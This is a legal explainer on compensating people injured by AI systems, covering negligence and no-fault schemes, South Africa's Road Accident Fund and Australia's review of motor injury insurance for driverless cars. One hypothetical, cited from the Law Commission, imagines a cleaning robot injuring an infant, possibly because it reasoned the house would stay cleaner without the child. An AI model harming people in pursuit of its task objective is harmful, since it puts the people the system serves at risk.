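# Injury compensation schemes when an AI system, not a careless person, causes the harm

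## What does a victim have to prove before a compensation scheme pays?

An injury compensation scheme is a standing arrangement, usually under a statute, that pays people who have suffered a particular kind of physical harm. Many countries have one scheme for road crashes and another for accidents at work, and some have others for medical injuries and for rare serious reactions to vaccines. The money comes from compulsory payments, such as a charge on each litre of fuel, a premium from each employer or a fee on each vaccine dose. Schemes differ widely in what an injured person has to prove. Some pay for a broken leg because the break happened at work, while others pay only if somebody's carelessness caused it.

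Legislatures wrote most of these rules when only people drove cars, read X-rays and drew up clinic lists. Software now does some of each. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which recommends law reform in England and Wales, reports that by 2025 the company Waymo was carrying passengers without a driver in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Its cars use an automated driving system, which is hardware and software that drives a vehicle without a human having to watch the road. If a scheme requires claimants to prove that a person was careless, someone injured by such a system may have nobody to name.

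### Negligence, strict liability and no-fault compensation

A claimant in a negligence suit has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take the care a reasonable person would have taken, and thereby caused an injury of a foreseeable kind. This test assumes a human actor. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 700. Basic Standard of Care* (2025), a model jury instruction for driving cases, begins, "A person must use reasonable care in driving a vehicle."

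An employer is also liable for the negligence of its staff, which lawyers call vicarious liability. According to Open Casebook's *Vicarious Liability*, a teaching text, the employer need not have broken any duty of its own, because its relationship with the employee is enough. But an employee must have been negligent. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3703. Legal Relationship Not Disputed* (2023), the matching jury instruction for employers, has blanks for the name of the employee or other agent and the wrong that person committed.

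Strict liability is legal responsibility for harm without proof of carelessness, but the claimant may still have to prove something else. Under product liability, which makes producers and sellers answer for harm from defective products, the claimant must prove the defect. In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Wendehorst would reserve the term "strict liability" for rules that require proof of little beyond causation, such as those European countries apply, with variations, to aircraft, railways, ships and motor vehicles. Most lawyers use the term for both.

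A no-fault scheme, such as workers' compensation, has no defendant and pays for a defined kind of injury whether or not anyone was careless. The law firm FBT Gibbons writes in *You Can't Sue a Robot* that workers' compensation is meant to avoid endless litigation over who was at fault, with insurance spreading the cost across all employers. In return, the worker usually loses the right to sue the employer for negligence, which is known as the exclusive remedy rule.

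Compensation can come from liability insurance or from a fund. A liability insurer promises to pay what its customer owes, so if the customer owes nothing because nobody can prove negligence, the insurer owes nothing either. A fund owes the victim directly, on terms set by statute, but those terms may still be narrow. South Africa's Road Accident Fund, for example, pays only if a particular person's negligence or other wrongful act caused the injury. People can also insure themselves, as they do with health cover. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that private insurance of this sort handles unexpected losses from AI more efficiently than no-fault liability would, though such insurance doesn't help people who never bought a policy.

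### Five parts of any scheme

Lawyers use the word "trigger" for the facts that a claimant must prove before a scheme has to pay. A trigger and the funding behind it have five parts, set out below for a fault-based road fund, a claim against the maker of a defective product (a lawsuit, included for comparison) and workers' compensation. Details vary from place to place.

| Part | Fault-based road fund | Defective product claim | Workers' compensation |
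|---|---|---|---|
| Event it covers | Injury from the driving of a motor vehicle | Injury from a product | Injury arising from work |
| Person who must have caused it | The driver, or sometimes the owner | The producer, or sometimes the importer or supplier | Nobody in particular |
| Standard that person must have failed | Reasonable care | The product was defective | None |
| Proof of causation | Carelessness caused the injury | The defect caused the injury | The work caused the injury |
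| Who pays in the end | Road users, unless the fund recovers from the driver | The producer and its insurer | Employers, unless the insurer recovers from someone else |

The bottom row is separate because paying the victim may not settle who finally bears the cost. Schemes and insurers often have a right of recovery, which lets them reclaim the money from whoever was responsible.

The wording of the covered event can also implicitly require a person. Suppose a statute covers injury "from the driving of a motor vehicle". If driving implies a driver, a court could hold that nobody was driving an empty car, so no covered event took place. A legislature can prevent this with a deeming rule, a clause that tells a court to treat something as true, for example that a company is the driver of its driverless car.

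### Why software cannot be the careless party

In law, only persons can be negligent, meaning human beings and bodies such as companies that the law treats as persons. An AI system is neither, so, as the Law Commission points out, nobody can sue or prosecute it. Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 enacted laws denying AI legal personhood, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), and Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. By contrast, the European Parliament called in 2017 for some form of "electronic personhood" for sophisticated robots. Wendehorst objects partly on practical grounds. A robot has no money, so somebody would have to fund or insure it, and the law would still have to decide who.

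If a clinic's receptionist carelessly books a patient for the wrong injection, the clinic is liable for the receptionist's negligence. If a program makes the same booking, there is no negligence for the clinic to answer for unless a person was careless in choosing, setting up or supervising the program. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which issues legal statements on how English private law applies to new technology, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, it concludes that an employer can be vicariously liable for an employee who misuses an AI tool, but not for the tool itself. Wendehorst notes that this gives employers an incentive to hand work to machines, and discusses extending vicarious liability to machines that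 replace staff.

The Taskforce did leave a way round through non-delegable duties, where the person who owes the duty stays responsible whoever carries out the task. Examples are an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to its patients. In *You could be liable for not using AI*, the barrister Mandagere (2026) repeats the Taskforce's example of an NHS trust that buys a diagnostic tool and cannot escape a patient's claim by blaming the developer for a defect. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the trust is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the tool to be used.

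This large exception may matter more to hospital patients and workers in England than anything else in the statement. It is also untested. The statement does not bind courts, and very few AI cases have reached them. Mandagere lists operations on the highway that endanger road users among the non-delegable duties, but English courts developed that category for work such as digging up the street, and it is unclear whether it would cover a driverless taxi. A scheme whose statute requires a particular person's negligence also might not accept a duty of this sort instead.

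### Looking for fault in the people around it

Otherwise the claimant must show that an owner, operator, employer or developer was at fault. The Law Commission gives an example in which the claimant would find no such fault. A company sells an autonomous household cleaning robot. Its makers designed it to recognise people and avoid hurting them, tested it extensively, followed every applicable standard, and never saw it harm anyone. In one home it injures an infant while cleaning. Nobody knows whether it misclassified the infant as rubbish or calculated that the house would stay cleaner with the infant out of the way.

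The Law Commission thinks the defendants' obvious argument, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, is weak. English negligence law requires only the kind of harm to be foreseeable, not the exact mechanism, and a machine that moves around the same rooms as a baby could plainly hurt the baby somehow. Even a very small risk can count as foreseeable. But the claim fails if the makers took all reasonable precautions, because they then broke no duty, and there may be no one liable at all.

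Others see foreseeability itself as the weak point. Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2021), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around*, argue that some machine-learning systems behave in ways that are not legally foreseeable, and they want an industry-funded guarantee scheme to pay where a lawsuit cannot succeed. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues that the law could handle older tools because either the user controlled the output or the developer could foresee the uses, and that autonomous agents weaken both the user's control and the developer's foresight.

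Much of this disagreement comes from how broadly courts describe the harm. It is foreseeable that a robot will injure a child, but perhaps not that it will classify a child as litter. Courts that use the broad description find every AI harm foreseeable, as the Law Commission fears they might, because everyone expects AI to do unexpected things. Foreseeability then rules out no claims, and the case depends entirely on whether somebody took reasonable care.

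Since January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They may still contest causation and foreseeability and point to other people's fault. The claimant in a negligence case still has to prove a careless act.

Opacity makes the careless act harder to find even where there was one. Developers guard the technical details of their models as trade secrets. With full access, experts still may not be able to say why a model produced a given output, and the Law Commission expects claimants to need expensive expert evidence merely to try. English courts have some doctrines that ease the burden, and Mandagere goes through how the Taskforce would apply them to AI:

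- A court can read the claimant's evidence generously where the defendant's own breach of duty caused the gap in the record, as when a developer ought to have logged a system's inputs and didn't.
- In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services*, the court accepted proof that the defendant's breach had materially increased the risk of the injury, because science could not show more. A black-box system might justify a similar relaxation.
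- Where several wrongdoers together caused one injury, it can be enough that each materially contributed to it.

These help with causation, but each requires a breach of duty. They help a claimant who can show that the developer failed to keep logs, but not the family of the infant in the robot example, because the makers there did everything properly.

The number of companies involved can also complicate a claim. In the Law Commission's medical example, one firm trains a general model, a contractor adapts it for diagnosis, a specialist supplies the extra data, a software house builds the program around it, and a healthcare provider uses it with patients. The provider can stop using the tool but had little say in its design, while the data company greatly influenced the result but has no contact with patients. The courts have dealt with long supply chains before. *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the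 foundation of modern English negligence law, made the maker of a bottle of ginger beer answerable for a snail in it, although somebody else had sold the bottle. But a snail is easy to trace to a bottling plant, whereas with software it is unsettled which of these firms owes the patient a duty.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) concluded that English law can generally handle AI harms without a new liability regime. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that AI upsets the assumptions on which liability law depends, including linear causation and provable negligence. They differ partly because the Taskforce was answering a different question, whether courts can reach a decision under existing principles. Courts usually can, but the decision may be that nobody pays. In the absence of fault, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", according to the Taskforce's statement as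 quoted in Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The victim therefore bears the loss unless the case falls within the narrow scope of product liability.

The Law Commission notes that victims can also go uncompensated when no automation is involved. A driver who faints at the wheel without warning can injure a pedestrian without being at fault, and fault-based schemes have never compensated such victims. This was tolerable because a careless person was so often responsible in other cases. Automation removes the human from ordinary accidents as well as rare ones.

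### Three ways for a scheme to fail

Refusal is the plainest. The statute requires a negligent driver or doctor, there was none, and the claim ends.

A scheme may also formally cover an injury while making it much harder to prove than it used to be. A pedestrian who once needed a witness to testify that the driver ran a red light now needs vehicle logs, perhaps a court order to get them, and an engineer to interpret them. Many claims are worth less than the engineer's fee, so those claimants will give up, and the scheme's statistics may not reveal the problem.

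In the last failure, the scheme pays the victim on time but cannot use its right of recovery, typically because it would have to prove the negligence that the victim did not have to prove. The cost then stays with whoever finances the scheme, such as motorists buying fuel or employers paying premiums. The Law Commission's account of product liability offers a useful test of whether they should bear it. It says one purpose of product liability is to put responsibility on those in the supply chain best able to reduce the harm and insure against it. Motorists who neither built nor ran the system are poorly placed to do either.

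### Four test cases

Four invented cases put different parts of a scheme under strain.

An empty driverless taxi hits a pedestrian on a crossing at dusk. The operator has done every sensor check and software update, nobody was steering remotely, and investigators find no fault in the car's maintenance. If a human had been driving, the first question would be whether they kept a lookout, as the Judicial Council of California requires of drivers. Nobody in the taxi had that job, so it is unclear whose conduct to judge and by what standard.

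A mobile robot in a warehouse crushes a worker against a rack. The employer bought it from an established maker, fenced off its routes and trained the staff, and no colleague was operating it. FBT Gibbons treats a factory robot that injures a worker as a familiar kind of workers' compensation case. The event and its cause look straightforward to prove, but it is less clear who ultimately bears the cost.

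A hospital program marks a scan as clear although the scan shows a tumour. Only flagged scans go to a radiologist, so no clinician looks at this one, and the patient learns of the cancer a year later. The Law Commission describes current practice as an arrangement in which a trained professional may check the output before it reaches the patient. A court can judge that professional's care, but in this case there is no such professional. Causation is also harder to prove, because the program did not give the patient cancer, and the patient has to show what an earlier diagnosis would have changed.

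A scheduling program lists a child with a weakened immune system for a live vaccine, which doctors normally withhold from such children. A nurse follows the list and gives the injection, and the child falls seriously ill. The vaccine itself was not defective. The family could blame the nurse for not checking the record, the clinic for trusting the list, or the software company for the list. A scheme that covers reactions to the vaccine may never have to decide which of them was at fault, unless its rules treat a wrongly chosen vaccine as a medical mistake and exclude it.

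## Would South Africa's Road Accident Fund pay the victim of a driverless car?

If the empty taxi in the first test case hit the pedestrian in Johannesburg, the claim would go to the Road Accident Fund, a state body that compensates people injured on South African roads. The fund gets most of its money from a fuel levy and does the job that compulsory liability insurance does in many other countries. It would almost certainly refuse to pay in this case, because the operator did every check and update. The law might also stop the pedestrian from suing the company that owns the taxi.

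South Africa's *Road Accident Fund Act* (1996) set up the fund to compensate for harm "wrongfully caused by the driving of motor vehicles". Under section 17(1), in its July 2019 wording, the claimant must show a bodily injury that arose from the driving of a motor vehicle and was due to the "negligence or other wrongful act" of the driver, the owner or an on-duty employee of the owner. Under section 19(a), the fund owes nothing if neither the driver nor the owner would have been liable in an ordinary lawsuit.

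In *Road Accident Fund v Abrahams*, Acting Judge Makgoka (2018) explained for the Supreme Court of Appeal that section 17 only puts the fund in the wrongdoer's place. Whether there is any liability to take over depends on the law of delict, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. If the car had no driver and its owner was careful, the fund has no liability to take over.

Jacobs (2020), in *Regulations regarding autonomous vehicles and their use in South Africa*, found that the country had no legislation on autonomous vehicles, so the answer has to come from the general wording of the Road Accident Fund Act.

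### Is anybody driving an empty taxi?

The taxi should qualify as a motor vehicle, which the Act defines as any vehicle designed or adapted to travel on a road by fuel, gas or electricity. Courts consider what the builder intended and whether a reasonable person would expect the vehicle to ordinarily be used on roads. Erasmus (2022), in *A Proposed Liability Regime for Autonomous Vehicles in Instances of Personal Liability*, describes a case in which a mobile generator for parked jumbo jets failed this test. He thinks driverless cars pass it, and reports that the legal scholars Millard and Huneberg agree that they are already motor vehicles under the Act and will remain so unless Parliament excludes them.

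But the injury must also arise from driving, which, as Makgoka noted, the Act does not define. *Road Accident Fund Steps into the Shoes of the Insured Owner* (Subramanien and Govender, 2019), a case note on *Abrahams*, gives the meaning that Judge Corbett adopted in 1965. Driving is urging a vehicle on and directing or controlling it while it moves, together with incidental acts such as starting the engine and working the lights. Corbett had no reason to consider a driver that was not a person.

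Section 20(1) might supply a driver, because it treats any vehicle moving under mechanical power, gravity or momentum as driven by "the person in control of the vehicle". A court could hold that this person is the company that sends the taxi out, decides where it may go and can call it back. South African courts usually read the Act generously towards injured people, which favours this answer. But the rule identifies which person was driving and seems to assume that there was one, and if control means steering and braking from moment to moment, only the software had it.

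Section 20(2) of the Act comes closer to the driverless case. It deems a person who parks a car to be driving it if it later rolls downhill, even if they are elsewhere. No equivalent rule covers a car that drives off under its own power.

### Refused by the fund and barred from suing

Until August 2008, victims who had no claim against the fund, or only a limited one, could still sue the wrongdoer, according to the South African financial publication FAnews. An amendment then ended this. Section 21 now bars any claim against the owner, the driver or the driver's employer for bodily injury "caused by or arising from the driving of a motor vehicle". Section 17 contains the same phrase, so a court could hardly hold that somebody was driving the taxi for the purposes of one section but not the other.

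If the court decides that somebody was driving, the crash falls within the Act, but the fund refuses to pay because the pedestrian has no careless person to name. Section 21 then bars the pedestrian from suing the owner, which may be the same company that developed the software. A developer that doesn't own the taxi can be sued, unless the court has decided that it was the person in control. In that case it would count as the driver, and section 21 would protect it too.

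If nobody was driving, the fund refuses the claim, whatever the owner did, because no covered event took place. But section 21, which bars suits against the owner or driver, does not apply either, so the pedestrian can sue under ordinary law.

| Was somebody driving? | Was the owner careless? | Does the fund pay? | Can the victim sue the owner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
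| No | Yes | No | Yes, for negligence |
| No | No | No | Yes, but a negligence claim fails |

The second row is less harsh than it looks, because a negligence claim against a careful owner would fail even without the bar. If a developer owns the fleet and its engineers designed the software carelessly, the case belongs in the first row, because section 17 covers negligence by owners and their employees and is not limited to vehicle maintenance.

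Section 21 bars injury claims against a vehicle's owner, including claims that don't require proof of carelessness. If tests showed that a driverless taxi's software was defective although its engineers had taken reasonable care, the injured pedestrian might win a product liability claim, where one is available, against a developer that had sold the taxi. A developer that still owned the taxi could plead section 21. Companies that run their own driverless fleets would therefore have more protection than companies that sell their cars. Companies that lease their fleets from others might have the same protection, since the Act treats anyone who leases a vehicle for twelve months or longer as its owner.

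### Is a fund that owes nothing "unable to pay"?

The bar in section 21 has two exceptions. One is for people who suffer emotional shock on seeing or hearing of someone else's injury. The other applies if the fund "is unable to pay any compensation". A pedestrian whom the fund had turned away could argue that it was unable to pay because the Act gave it no authority to do so.

This reading stretches the word, and it would also undo the amendment, which was meant to end lawsuits over losses that the fund does not cover. The Constitutional Court upheld the abolition of those lawsuits in 2010, calling it a necessary and rational part of an interim scheme.

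The pedestrian has a better argument from fairness. Subramanien and Govender set out the principle that a statute restricting a common-law right should give people some advantage in return. South African workers' compensation follows this principle, because workers accept limited benefits but do not have to prove fault. The victim of a careful company's driverless taxi would lose the right to sue and receive nothing. The scheme the judges approved in 2010 was also an interim one, and Parliament had still not replaced it by October 2026. A court might read section 21 more narrowly for such a victim, but none has had to decide the point.

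The fund's lack of money also does not obviously count as inability to pay, since it does pay, though late. The Department of Transport's *Restructuring of the Road Accident Fund on a No-Fault Basis* (2010), a draft policy paper, describes the fund as bound to pay compensation whether or not it can afford to. Even if payments stopped, the exception would only let the pedestrian sue the owner, and the pedestrian would still have to prove carelessness or a defect.

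### Finding a careless owner

A victim's best chance of a successful claim is to show that the car's owner was at fault. Mogamat Abrahams was driving a vehicle owned by his father's employer when a tyre burst and the vehicle rolled. The fund argued that a driver in a single-vehicle crash could not claim, and that the burst tyre, not the driving, had caused his injuries. Makgoka and four other judges rejected both arguments. They held that an owner's failure to keep the tyres safe was enough, even though the blame "may have nothing to do with the actual driving". The court was ruling on a preliminary objection, so it assumed that Abrahams could prove the tyres were unsafe.

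The same reasoning would cover the owner of a driverless taxi who left a sensor dirty or put off a software update. It should also cover careless deployment by an owner with a perfect maintenance record, such as sending taxis along a badly lit road that the software handles poorly, or carrying on after several near misses at the same crossing. The fault need not be large. South African lawyers use the term "one-percenters" for blameless victims who can recover in full from the fund by showing that a driver or owner was as little as one per cent to blame. Subramanien and Govender count these claims among the features that make the fund resemble social security as much as insurance.

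*Abrahams* solves only half the problem, however. Corbett's 1965 judgment separated two questions, whether the injury physically arose from driving and whether somebody was to blame for it. Abrahams was at the wheel, so the first question was easy. If an empty driverless taxi hit a pedestrian, the fund could object that nobody was driving, even if the owner had been grossly careless. The pedestrian would then have to sue the owner directly and hope the owner had money or insurance.

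When the fund does pay, it can seldom reclaim the money from a careless owner, because section 25 limits recovery to a few situations involving drink, a missing driving licence or a failure to report the accident properly. The fund can pursue others whose negligence caused the loss, including a software supplier that doesn't own the vehicle, but it has to prove that negligence. If a developer ran its own fleet carelessly, people who buy petrol and diesel would usually bear the cost through the fuel levy, which the developer wouldn't pay if its taxis were electric.

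Another possible wrongdoer is the person inside the car. Erasmus, drawing on the South African writer Chengalroyen, argues that a driver or passenger who fails to take control in an emergency could commit the wrongful act that section 17 requires. This argument might work for a private car at Level 3 automation, where someone in the driving seat must be ready to take over. At Level 4, as Jacobs describes it, the car handles everything in certain situations and the occupant does not have to pay attention, so it is hard to call the occupant careless for not watching the road. A passenger in a driverless taxi may have no controls to take, and the taxi in the test case had no passenger.

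Counting passengers as drivers could also hurt them. Section 25 lets the fund reclaim its payment from a driver who lacked a required licence, or whose drunkenness was the sole cause of the accident. The fund might then try to recover money from passengers, and people who can't drive or have been drinking are among those with most reason to take a driverless taxi.

### How wide is "other wrongful act"?

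Section 17 covers negligence "or other wrongful act". If "other wrongful act" includes wrongs without carelessness, the pedestrian might not need to prove carelessness. A 2025 High Court judgment, *Mashengani v Road Accident Fund*, suggests otherwise. *Does the RAF attract liability for an intentional collision?*, a summary by the law firm Webber Wentzel, reports that Oscar Mashengani was fighting with another man near a tavern when the man deliberately drove into him. Judge Moshoana held that the fund exists for accidents, which happen by chance, and was not convinced that "other wrongful act" could mean anything but negligence. But Mashengani had based his case on negligence, so the judge did not need to settle what the phrase meant.

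The fund once accepted a wider view of "wrongful act". In *Van der Merwe v Road Accident Fund and Another* (Moseneke, 2006), a Constitutional Court case, a husband had knocked his wife down with a car and then reversed over her. The fund admitted that she could claim general damages, which cover harm such as pain and disfigurement. It disputed only her claim for financial losses, because of a rule about married couples' property. Since nobody contested her right to general damages, the case is weak authority on what "wrongful act" means, but it is hard to reconcile with *Mashengani*.

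Even the wider view may not cover the taxi. A man who runs over his wife on purpose is more to blame than a careless driver, but the owner in the test case is not to blame at all. The pedestrian would have to persuade a court that an owner can act wrongfully while taking every reasonable precaution. This might be possible if the owner is also the developer that supplied the taxi's defective software. If the developer would have been liable for the defect without proof of carelessness, section 19(a) would not exclude the claim, which would then depend on whether supplying the software was a "wrongful act".

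A claimant could also argue that an owner breaks the law by putting a car on the road with no driver. Jacobs notes that South Africa based its traffic law on the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty that requires a driver to remain in control of the vehicle at all times. The treaty binds states, however, so the claimant would need a domestic traffic rule with the same requirement, and would have to show that the breach caused the injury.

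After *Mashengani*, someone deliberately hit by a human driver can face the same problem as the victim of a driverless taxi. Webber Wentzel writes that someone in Mashengani's position should sue the attacker. But section 21 bars claims against drivers for injuries that arise from driving, and neither exception mentions intentional harm. Unless a court holds that the bar doesn't cover deliberate collisions, the victim gets nothing from anyone. A court that found a way around the bar for Mashengani, for instance by holding that the whole Act concerns only accidents, might be more willing to find one for the pedestrian.

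### Compulsory insurance on the aviation model

Erasmus would keep driverless cars out of the fund. He considers it too short of money to take on a new kind of vehicle, and argues that people who choose to use an unproven technology on shared roads should carry the risk even if they did nothing wrong. His model is the Civil Aviation Act of 2009. Section 8(2) lets people on the ground recover damages from an aircraft's registered owner without proving negligence, and section 8(5) requires insurance for such damage. He suggests amending the Road Accident Fund Act to exclude driverless cars from its definition of a motor vehicle or, preferably, passing a separate statute.

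Taking driverless cars out of the definition would at least end the double refusal, because section 21 applies only to motor vehicles. Whether the pedestrian was then paid would depend on which part of the aviation law Parliament copied. Erasmus quotes both provisions but bases his proposal on the duty to insure. Without strict liability, the insured defendant would owe the pedestrian in the test case nothing, so Parliament would need to copy section 8(2), which imposes it, to help the pedestrian.

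His other argument is that insurance premiums would make owners more careful. That is plausible for maintenance and for decisions about where to send the cars, but less so for the driving, which the owner doesn't do. He accepts that cost was probably a main reason South Africa gave up its earlier system of compulsory motor insurance, though companies with fleets of driverless taxis should find premiums easier to afford than ordinary motorists did.

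### The fund's finances and the failed no-fault reform

The fund's liabilities grew from R7.2 billion in 1997 to R31.1 billion in March 2008, according to the Department of Transport. Erasmus reports that by 2019 the Auditor-General was concerned about an accumulated deficit of R262 billion, and that creditors had obtained court orders against some of the fund's bank accounts and movable property.

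In October 2026 the fund told a parliamentary committee that it was paying out R25 billion a month and receiving R4 billion, according to a statement from Parliament republished as allAfrica's *Liquidity Challenges Facing the Road Accident Fund Concern the Portfolio Committee* (2026). The income figure is credible. *Comments on the Proposed Draft Road Accident Fund Amendment Bill, 2023* (2023), from OUTA, a South African campaign group against the misuse of taxes, puts the fund's net levy revenue for 2023 at R47.9 billion, or about R4 billion a month. The payout figure is implausible because it implies R300 billion a year, which is more than six times the levy income and more than the fund's whole deficit in 2019. The fund could not have found that much cash, so the R25 billion probably measures something else, such as claims awaiting payment, or covers a longer period.

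Proving fault is expensive. The Department of Transport calculated that between 2004 and 2008 the fund spent about R45 on administration, overheads and legal costs for every R100 it paid in compensation, and spent roughly four times as much on legal costs as on victims' medical expenses. Seven commissions of inquiry examined the system between 1954 and 2002, and the last recommended limited no-fault benefits. The department proposed a Road Accident Benefit Scheme for all road victims, whoever was to blame, which would probably have paid the pedestrian.

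The National Assembly rejected the bill for that scheme on 3 September 2020. Erasmus reports the criticisms that innocent victims could not sue the people responsible, blameworthy motorists would get the same benefits as everybody else, and poor people would have a reason to cause accidents. He imagines a beggar who gets himself run over to qualify for an income, but offers no evidence that this happens. The complaint about suing applied equally to the existing law, which had barred such suits since 2008. The complaint about blameworthy motorists was a real objection to paying regardless of fault, but it does not apply when a machine was driving and no motorist was to blame.

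The government published a different draft in September 2023, which would have limited the fund's liability and replaced compensation with "social benefits". OUTA objected that road victims would lose their full right to claim while people injured through medical negligence kept theirs, and that the draft would not reduce the fuel levy.

The fault requirement was still in place in late 2026. The transport minister, Barbara Creecy, told the committee in October that the focus was on a no-fault system, according to Parliament's statement. A week later she ruled out extra government money and rejected the fund's request for a levy of R3 a litre, according to allAfrica's *Road Accident Fund to Receive No Additional Govt Funding* (2026). She also said a clear schedule of benefits would need new legislation. If that legislation drops the fault requirement but still covers only injuries from driving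 "by any person", the fund could still refuse to pay victims of driverless taxis.

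## What did Australia find when it tested its road injury schemes against driverless cars?

Australia's National Transport Commission found that the chances of compensation for someone injured by an automated vehicle would depend on where the crash happened, and that some people would get nothing from the local road injury scheme. The country's transport ministers had called for a review of the schemes in November 2016. The commission, which proposes transport reforms to the ministers, published its analysis in a discussion paper, *Motor Accident Injury Insurance and Automated Vehicles* (2018). A policy paper of the same title (2019) reported the responses of insurers, lawyers and regulators, along with the ministers' decisions. The ministers agreed to extend every scheme to cover these injuries, with legislation due in late 2021. In October 2026 the government was still drafting the national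 law that was meant to accompany the change.

### One country, eight sets of rules

Each Australian state and territory has its own law requiring registered vehicles to carry injury insurance. In 2018 Victoria, New South Wales, Tasmania and the Northern Territory paid at least some benefits without proof of fault. Western Australia, South Australia, Queensland and the Australian Capital Territory required claimants to prove that an insured person, such as the driver or owner, was negligent. Some schemes mix the two. In New South Wales, for example, injured people could get limited benefits without proving fault but could claim damages only if an owner or driver had been careless. The National Injury Insurance Scheme also pays for the treatment and care of people with catastrophic injuries, whoever was to blame.

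The agencies that run or regulate these schemes told the National Transport Commission how each law would treat a crash with the driving system engaged. If the empty taxi in the first test case hit the pedestrian in Melbourne, the pedestrian would probably get the usual benefits, because Victoria expected courts to read its definition of a transport accident as including automated vehicles. In Perth, the ordinary scheme covers only injuries caused by a person's negligent driving, so a pedestrian with a broken leg would get nothing from it. A pedestrian with a severed spinal cord might get treatment and care, because Western Australia's separate Act on catastrophic injuries requires neither negligence nor a driver. Compensation for lost earnings would still depend on proving negligence.

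Victims whom a scheme refused could still go to court, unlike some of those whom South Africa's fund turns away. The Commission expected the Australian victims to sue for negligence or breach of contract, or to claim under the product liability rules in the Australian Consumer Law.

All eight statutes cover injuries from "the driving of the vehicle" and injuries from a vehicle running or moving out of control. If a court held that nobody was driving, a claim might still succeed under the words about control. The Commission thought a driverless car that hit someone would usually count as out of control, because a driving system that works as promised and obeys the road rules should not hit anyone. But a system that works perfectly might still have to choose between two collisions, and then the car would not be out of control. In a fault-based state, the loss of control must also be the fault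 of somebody the scheme insures.

Victoria, New South Wales and Western Australia defined a driver to include the person in charge of the vehicle. That could cover whoever chose the route and sent the car off. New South Wales foresaw a problem, since that person might be outside the state, or even outside Australia, when the car hits someone.

### Rules written for human error

The National Transport Commission gave three reasons why victims of driverless cars might not be compensated. The definitions were not written with self-driving vehicles in mind. Many of the laws required someone to be at fault. The schemes were also designed for human error, but crashes that happen while the driving system is engaged are more likely to be caused by faulty software, sensors or communications.

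The last reason is partly financial, because a careless driver usually causes one crash, but a defect shared by a whole fleet could cause many. Only Queensland's scheme mentioned vehicle defects that make a car run out of control, and even there a claim still required a wrongful act by a person. RACQ, a Queensland motoring club that also sells insurance, doubted that the existing idea of a mechanical defect would cover a technical one.

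Others pointed to crashes that can't be blamed on just the driver or just the software. Insurance Australia Group, a large insurer, said a telephone network or a sensor on a stop sign could fail, leaving the car without information it needs. It wanted the legislation to mention these crashes. The Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession, described a hypothetical crash in which a software defect prompts the person in the car to grab the wheel, and their careless swerve then contributes to the crash.

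The Insurance Commission of Western Australia, the state's public injury insurer, said it was wrong to call the schemes' limits a barrier, because the schemes were never meant to cover manufacturers' negligence or defective products. It argued that the makers of driving systems were creating a new risk and should buy new insurance for it.

### Six options, and one clear favourite

The National Transport Commission received 25 submissions on six options.

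| Option | How an injured person would claim | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the law alone | Try the existing scheme and sue if it refuses | No support |
| Exclude driverless crashes from the schemes | Sue for negligence, a defective product or breach of contract | Support only from Western Australia's state insurer |
| Extend the existing schemes | Claim from the local scheme, as after any other crash | Support from nearly everyone |
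| Set up a separate scheme for automated vehicles | Claim from the new scheme | Little support in the short term |
| Agree national minimum benchmarks | Depends on how each state meets them | Some support, often as an aid to extending the schemes |
| Let one private policy cover all of a vehicle's liabilities | Claim from that insurer | Little support |

Extending the schemes to driverless cars was the preferred option mainly because it helps injured people quickly. The schemes pay for treatment early and help people recover, which lawsuits were not designed to do. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, which enforces the consumer law, advised against relying on that law because every victim would have to start a case in a court or tribunal, and many would give up.

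Automated vehicles were expected to be a small part of the fleet for years, so a separate scheme would have had high running costs for few claims. People might also not have known which scheme to approach. The single private policy would have forced Victoria, Tasmania, Western Australia and the Northern Territory to open their publicly underwritten schemes to private insurers.

Many of the 25 submissions came from bodies that run, regulate or sell the existing insurance and had reason to prefer a modest change. But Maurice Blackburn, a law firm that acts for injured people, also backed extending the schemes, as did the Australian Motorcycle Council and the car industry's trade body.

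Western Australia's insurer suggested excluding driverless crashes and requiring makers to insure against them. The Commission replied that victims might then have to choose between two insurers before anyone had established whether a person or the software was driving. That is a good reason to give victims one place to claim, but it does not answer the insurer's complaint about who would bear the cost. The ministers dealt with that complaint through conditions on recovery.

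### Neither better nor worse off

The ministers adopted eight principles for the new rules. The best known, parity, is that a person injured while a driving system was engaged should be neither better nor worse off than one injured by a human driver. The 2018 draft required only that the person be no worse off. South Australia's treasury department explained that adding "better" would make the rights the same in both cases. The Commission also limited the comparison to people within one state or territory, so the principle does not require a pedestrian injured in Perth to receive as much as one injured in Melbourne.

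The parity principle covers procedure as well as money. A victim who wins a sum after three years in court is worse off than one who got the same sum by filling in a form. On that reading, leaving people to sue would break the principle even if every lawsuit succeeded.

Parity is easy to apply in a no-fault state, because the scheme pays for crashes whoever caused them. It is harder in a fault-based state, where a pedestrian hit by a careful human driver gets no compensation for an ordinary injury. If the scheme paid everyone injured by a driving system, they would be better off than people hit by careful drivers, which parity also forbids. To keep strict parity, someone would have to judge whether a reasonable driver would, for example, have seen the pedestrian at dusk and stopped in time. An assessor might be able to do this from the car's speed, position and braking, without examining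 its software.

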